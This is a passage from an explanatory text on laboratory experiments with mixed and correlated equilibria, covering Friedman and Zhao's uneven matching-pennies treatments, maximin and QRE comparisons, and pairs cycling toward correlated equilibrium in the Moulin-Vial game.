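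| a | Replicator speeds | Correlations predicted by immediate responses | Correlations observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4.236 | 1.4, 1.4 | −0.45, 0.87 | −0.46, 0.85 |
| −0.618 | 0, 0.5 | 0.13, 1.00 | 0.48, 0.84 |
| 0.234 | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.83, 0.59 | 0.91, 0.33 |
| 1.618 | 0.9, 0 | 1.00, −0.05 | 0.98, 0.23 |
| 4.236 | 1.8, 0.6 | 1.00, −0.05 | 1.00, 0.01 |

Nash equilibrium predicts the same play in all five treatments, with no rotation. When one pattern had a replicator speed of zero, the other dominated, as the speeds predicted. Wang and colleagues also expected patterns with equal speeds to be equally strong, but the two-fifths pattern was stronger at a = −4.236 and the one-fifth pattern at a = 0.234. The estimate based on immediate responses predicted both differences. Comparing pattern strengths could therefore distinguish between rules that predict the same eigenvectors, if each rule also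 specifies how random choices disturb the population.

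## How matching, timing and explicit mixing change the results

Experiments on mixed equilibria differ in how they match players, whether players choose in rounds, and whether players can choose a mixture directly. In *When are mixed equilibria relevant?*, Friedman and Zhao (2021) varied all three. They always used two populations, so they did not test the change from one population to two that altered play in Oprea and colleagues' Hawk-Dove experiment.

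### Two games and two candidate mixtures

The games are uneven versions of matching pennies. The row player's points come first.

| AMPa | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 800, 0 | 0, 200 |
| Bottom | 0, 200 | 200, 0 |

| AMPb | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 300, 100 | 100, 300 |
| Bottom | 100, 200 | 700, 100 |

Let a be the probability of Top and b the probability of Left. In AMPa, the row player expects 800b from Top and 200(1 − b) from Bottom, which are equal at b = 0.2. The column player expects 200(1 − a) from Left and 200a from Right, which are equal at a = 0.5. In the Nash equilibrium, the row player therefore plays Top 50% of the time and the column player plays Left 20% of the time.

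A maximin mixture has the highest guaranteed payoff. A row player in AMPa who plays Top with probability a earns 800a against Left and 200(1 − a) against Right. The guaranteed payoff is the lower of these two amounts, and it is highest when they are equal, at a = 0.2, where it is 160 points. The same calculation for the column player gives b = 0.5 and a guarantee of 100.

The row player also earns 160 at the Nash equilibrium, but only if the column player plays Left 20% of the time. If the column player always plays Right, the row player earns 100 with the Nash mixture and still earns 160 with the maximin mixture. A cautious player might therefore prefer maximin. In AMPb, the Nash equilibrium is 33% Top and 75% Left, while maximin is 75% Top and 67% Left.

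### Why the three features should matter

With mean matching, players' feedback doesn't depend on which opponent they happen to meet. Suppose 30% of column players in AMPa choose Left. Top then earns 240 on average and Bottom 140, but a row player who meets a single opponent will do better with Bottom 70% of the time. If she follows her latest result, she will usually choose Bottom, even though Top earns more on average.

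A player who must choose a single action plays it 100% of the time at that moment, so without explicit mixtures only a group can show an intermediate frequency. If two players restricted to single actions keep best replying to each other and spend equal time at each of the four combinations of actions, each plays both actions equally often on average, whatever the payoffs. In Friedman and Zhao's experiment, players who chose mixtures also received the expected payoff, which removed luck from payoffs even in pairs.

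In continuous time, players seldom act at the same instant, so each can react to the other's latest choice, and smaller steps should reduce overshooting.

### Where Nash equilibrium predicted well

Zhao (2021), in *Essays on Bimatrix Games in the Laboratory*, reports detailed results from eight sessions at the University of California, Santa Cruz, one for each combination of the three features. In discrete time, choices took effect every six seconds. Random pairs stayed together for a 90-second period before changing partners, while periods with mean matching lasted 150 seconds. Zhao left out the first 18 seconds of each period and the first period after each change of game.

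The table gives average play and the mean straight-line distance from each prediction. Zhao calculated the distances before averaging them, so the mean distance can be larger than the distance between average play and the prediction.

| | Top | Left | From Nash | From an even split | From maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMPa, mean matching | 60.5% | 28.9% | 0.150 | 0.255 | 0.463 |
| AMPa, random pairs | 50.1% | 44.0% | 0.247 | 0.115 | 0.321 |
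| AMPb, mean matching | 37.1% | 63.2% | 0.157 | 0.224 | 0.398 |
| AMPb, random pairs | 52.3% | 51.9% | 0.313 | 0.124 | 0.295 |

Of the three predictions, Nash equilibrium was the most accurate under mean matching and an even split was the most accurate for random pairs. A third game, with a pure equilibrium that players can find by eliminating dominated actions, provides a benchmark for the errors. Play was still 0.22 from that equilibrium under mean matching and 0.28 in random pairs, so a distance of 0.15 from a mixed equilibrium is fairly good by comparison.

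Zhao also estimated how the features interact. Averaged over AMPa and AMPb, the estimates imply these distances:

| | From Nash | From an even split |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs, discrete, one action | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Random pairs, discrete, mixtures | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Random pairs, continuous, one action | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Random pairs, continuous, mixtures | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Mean matching, discrete, one action | 0.18 | 0.22 |
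| Mean matching, discrete, mixtures | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Mean matching, continuous, one action | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Mean matching, continuous, mixtures | 0.11 | 0.24 |

Nash equilibrium predicted play clearly better than an even split only when players had both mean matching and explicit mixtures. With that combination, timing made almost no difference. In random pairs, continuous time moved average play further from equilibrium, although smaller steps should have brought it closer.

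Luck cannot explain the whole effect of matching. Players who chose mixtures faced no luck, yet pairs using mixtures were at least 0.25 from Nash equilibrium, while groups were only about 0.10 from it. Individual players' swings may also partly cancel out in a group, so that everyone faces a steadier opponent. These swings were wide, with a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points in players' mixtures, compared with zero if they had held the equilibrium mixture. Restricting players to one action increased the standard deviation to 48 points, and the same restriction was also associated with wider swings in Cason and colleagues' heat-map experiment.

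These comparisons rest on few independent groups. Each row of the second table comes from one session, so a difference between two rows may reflect differences between the participants. The comparison of matching protocols is stronger because it has four sessions per protocol. However, the significance levels for the interaction terms are unreliable because Zhao estimated eleven coefficients from eight sessions.

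Friedman and Zhao recommended Nash equilibrium for describing average play in population games. But Zhao's chapter concludes that mixed equilibrium is "relevant over a narrower range of circumstances than might have been supposed", and that Nash equilibrium is a crude approximation even of the long-run average.

### Maximin and play with errors

Friedman and Zhao report that Nash equilibrium beat maximin in every treatment. On average, however, maximin was slightly closer for random pairs in AMPb, although the medians favour Nash. Neither result is much evidence about maximin, because an even split is 0.30 from both predictions in both games, so play near an even split will be about equally far from each.

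Maximin has also done poorly in games designed to favour it. *An experimental investigation of unprofitable games* (Morgan and Sefton, 2002) studied two games in which, as in AMPa, maximin guarantees players the payoff they expect at the Nash equilibrium. Players avoided the Nash strategies, as critics of Nash equilibrium had argued, but did not turn to maximin instead. Neither prediction accounted for more than 53% of choices in either game, and players did not converge on either one with experience.

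In *Mixed strategies in an unprofitable game*, Noussair and Willinger (2011) let players choose probabilities explicitly. Play was far from both Nash equilibrium and maximin, but quantal response equilibrium (QRE) predicted average play well. Zhao's chapter instead reports that the closest QRE was always at or very near either Nash equilibrium or an even split. AMPa under mean matching seems to be an exception. At a precision of 0.025 per point, its QRE is 63% Top and 22% Left, which is 0.07 from average play, compared with 0.14 for Nash equilibrium. QRE has an advantage in this comparison because its precision parameter was chosen after the fact, but it does explain why row players favoured Top. Column players chose Left more than 20% of the time, which made Top the better action.

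### Direction and lasting cycles

In both games, play should move from Top and Left to Top and Right, then to Bottom and Right, then to Bottom and Left, and back to the start. This was the most common direction in all treatments. With one action at a time in AMPb, Zhao's estimates give:

| | Predicted direction | Opposite direction | Both switched | Neither switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete, every six seconds | 42% | 11% | 21% | 26% |
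| Continuous, every half-second | 27% | 3% | 3% | 68% |

Zhao suggests that players who switched together in discrete time may have been anticipating each other. They could also have switched together by chance, because two players who choose at random with equal odds both switch in 25% of rounds. The gap between 42% and 11% is good evidence that players responded to payoffs, since chance cannot explain it.

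The size of the payoff difference also mattered. Zhao fitted a model in which players adjust their mixture in proportion to regret. Regret is the payoff they lose by not playing the best reply, measured as a share of the game's highest possible payoff. In AMPb with random pairs, discrete time and explicit mixtures, a regret of 10% moved the row player's mixture by about 11 percentage points per round.

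Simulations of the fitted continuous-time model settled into a cycle around the Nash equilibrium, with a radius of about 0.09 and a period of roughly 25 seconds. The cycle persists because the model adjusts in half-second steps, and its size depends on how fast players react. If Top pays D more than Bottom, a row player's regret is proportional to (1 − a)D, so the model is a version of the Smith dynamic from the attacker-defender games. That dynamic converges in both AMPa and AMPb when adjustment is continuous, so the cycle does not show that the equilibrium is unstable.

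### When cycling produces a correlated equilibrium

Friedman and colleagues studied a game in which players can earn more by cycling than by reaching the Nash equilibrium. Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial proposed the game in 1978.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0 | 100, 200 | 200, 100 |
| Middle | 200, 100 | 0, 0 | 100, 200 |
| Bottom | 100, 200 | 200, 100 | 0, 0 |

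In the only Nash equilibrium, both players independently choose each action a third of the time. Their choices pay nothing in a third of rounds, and they earn 100 on average across all rounds.

A correlated equilibrium assigns probabilities to combinations of actions instead of to each player's actions separately. A player who knows her own action in the combination, but not her opponent's, must have no reason to change it. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' actions are independent.

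Suppose each of the six combinations that pay something has probability one sixth. A row player assigned Top knows that her opponent is equally likely to play Centre or Right. She expects 150 from Top, 50 from Middle and 100 from Bottom, so she stays with Top. The same holds for every other action and for the column player. Each player earns 150 on average.

Players in a correlated equilibrium are usually described as following an outside signal, such as a traffic light. In this game, best replies can coordinate their actions in the same way. Starting from Top and Centre, the row player gains by moving to Bottom, then the column player gains by moving to Left, and so on through all six combinations that pay something. If the players spend equal time at each combination, their average joint play is the correlated equilibrium above, although each player still uses every action a third of the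 time.

Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2000 that in any finite game, the frequencies of action combinations approach the set of correlated equilibria if every player follows a certain rule. Each player looks back at every round in which they used their current action and works out what another action would have earned. If the other action would have earned more, they switch to it with a probability proportional to the difference. A correlated equilibrium is a set of frequencies at which no such switch would have earned a player more. The players need no signal because they all respond to the same history.

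The theorem does not specify which correlated equilibrium play will approach, or how quickly. In one of Friedman and colleagues' simulations, play stayed at a single combination from about round 2,000 to round 4,500. The next lasting combination held until about round 10,000.

### What pairs did in fifty rounds

Friedman and colleagues ran 24 online sessions with 274 people recruited at Monash University, 138 of whom played this game. Pairs stayed together for 50 rounds. The screen showed either what each action would have earned in place of the current one (the counterfactual display) or what each action had earned on average. Some players also saw their payoff table and their opponent's actions and payoffs. The results cover the last 30 rounds.

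| | Rounds that paid nothing | Pairs whose average payoffs fit a correlated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 33% | |
| Correlated equilibrium paying 150 | 0% | |
| Counterfactual display, less information | 15% | 43% |
| Average display, less information | 21% | 20% |
| Counterfactual display, more information | 16% | 35% |
| Average display, more information | 22% | 29% |

Average payoffs were between about 117 and 127 points. Each action's share of a player's choices was within eight percentage points of one third, so either side's choices alone would have shown little sign of a departure from Nash equilibrium. Engle-Warnick and Hopkins's fixed pairs had also avoided combinations that paid both players nothing.

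There is good evidence that choices were linked. In their 2021 working paper, Friedman and colleagues calculate that about 60 independent observations with these frequencies would be enough to reject independent play under the counterfactual display, compared with 118 to 155 under the average display. Three of the four treatments had more pairs than the number of observations required, and each pair played 30 of the rounds counted.

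The evidence from individual pairs is weaker. Friedman and colleagues' chance benchmark was 11%, the share of the possible payoff range that fits some correlated equilibrium. But the Nash payoff is on the edge of that region, so pairs who randomised independently could easily land inside it. The researchers also counted the pairs in a disc of the same area around the Nash payoff, which is a better comparison. Under the counterfactual display, but not the average display, more pairs were in the correlated equilibrium region than in the disc.

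Players were more likely to switch to an action when it would have earned more, as the theorem assumes. Unlike the players in Hart and Mas-Colell's model, most also responded to how much worse the alternatives would have been. Correlated equilibrium was less successful in a version of Hawk-Dove that the other 136 people played. When those players had more information, the most common outcome was for both to give way, which paid well but is not a correlated equilibrium.

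Correlated equilibrium cannot explain the results from AMPa either. Write TL for the probability of Top and Left, and so on. The conditions for a correlated equilibrium require

TR ≥ BR ≥ 4BL ≥ 4TL ≥ TR,

so all these quantities must be equal. That leaves only the Nash equilibrium, with TR and BR at 40% and the other two at 10%. The random pairs in AMPa, who played Left 44% of the time on average, were therefore as far from correlated equilibrium as they were from Nash equilibrium.
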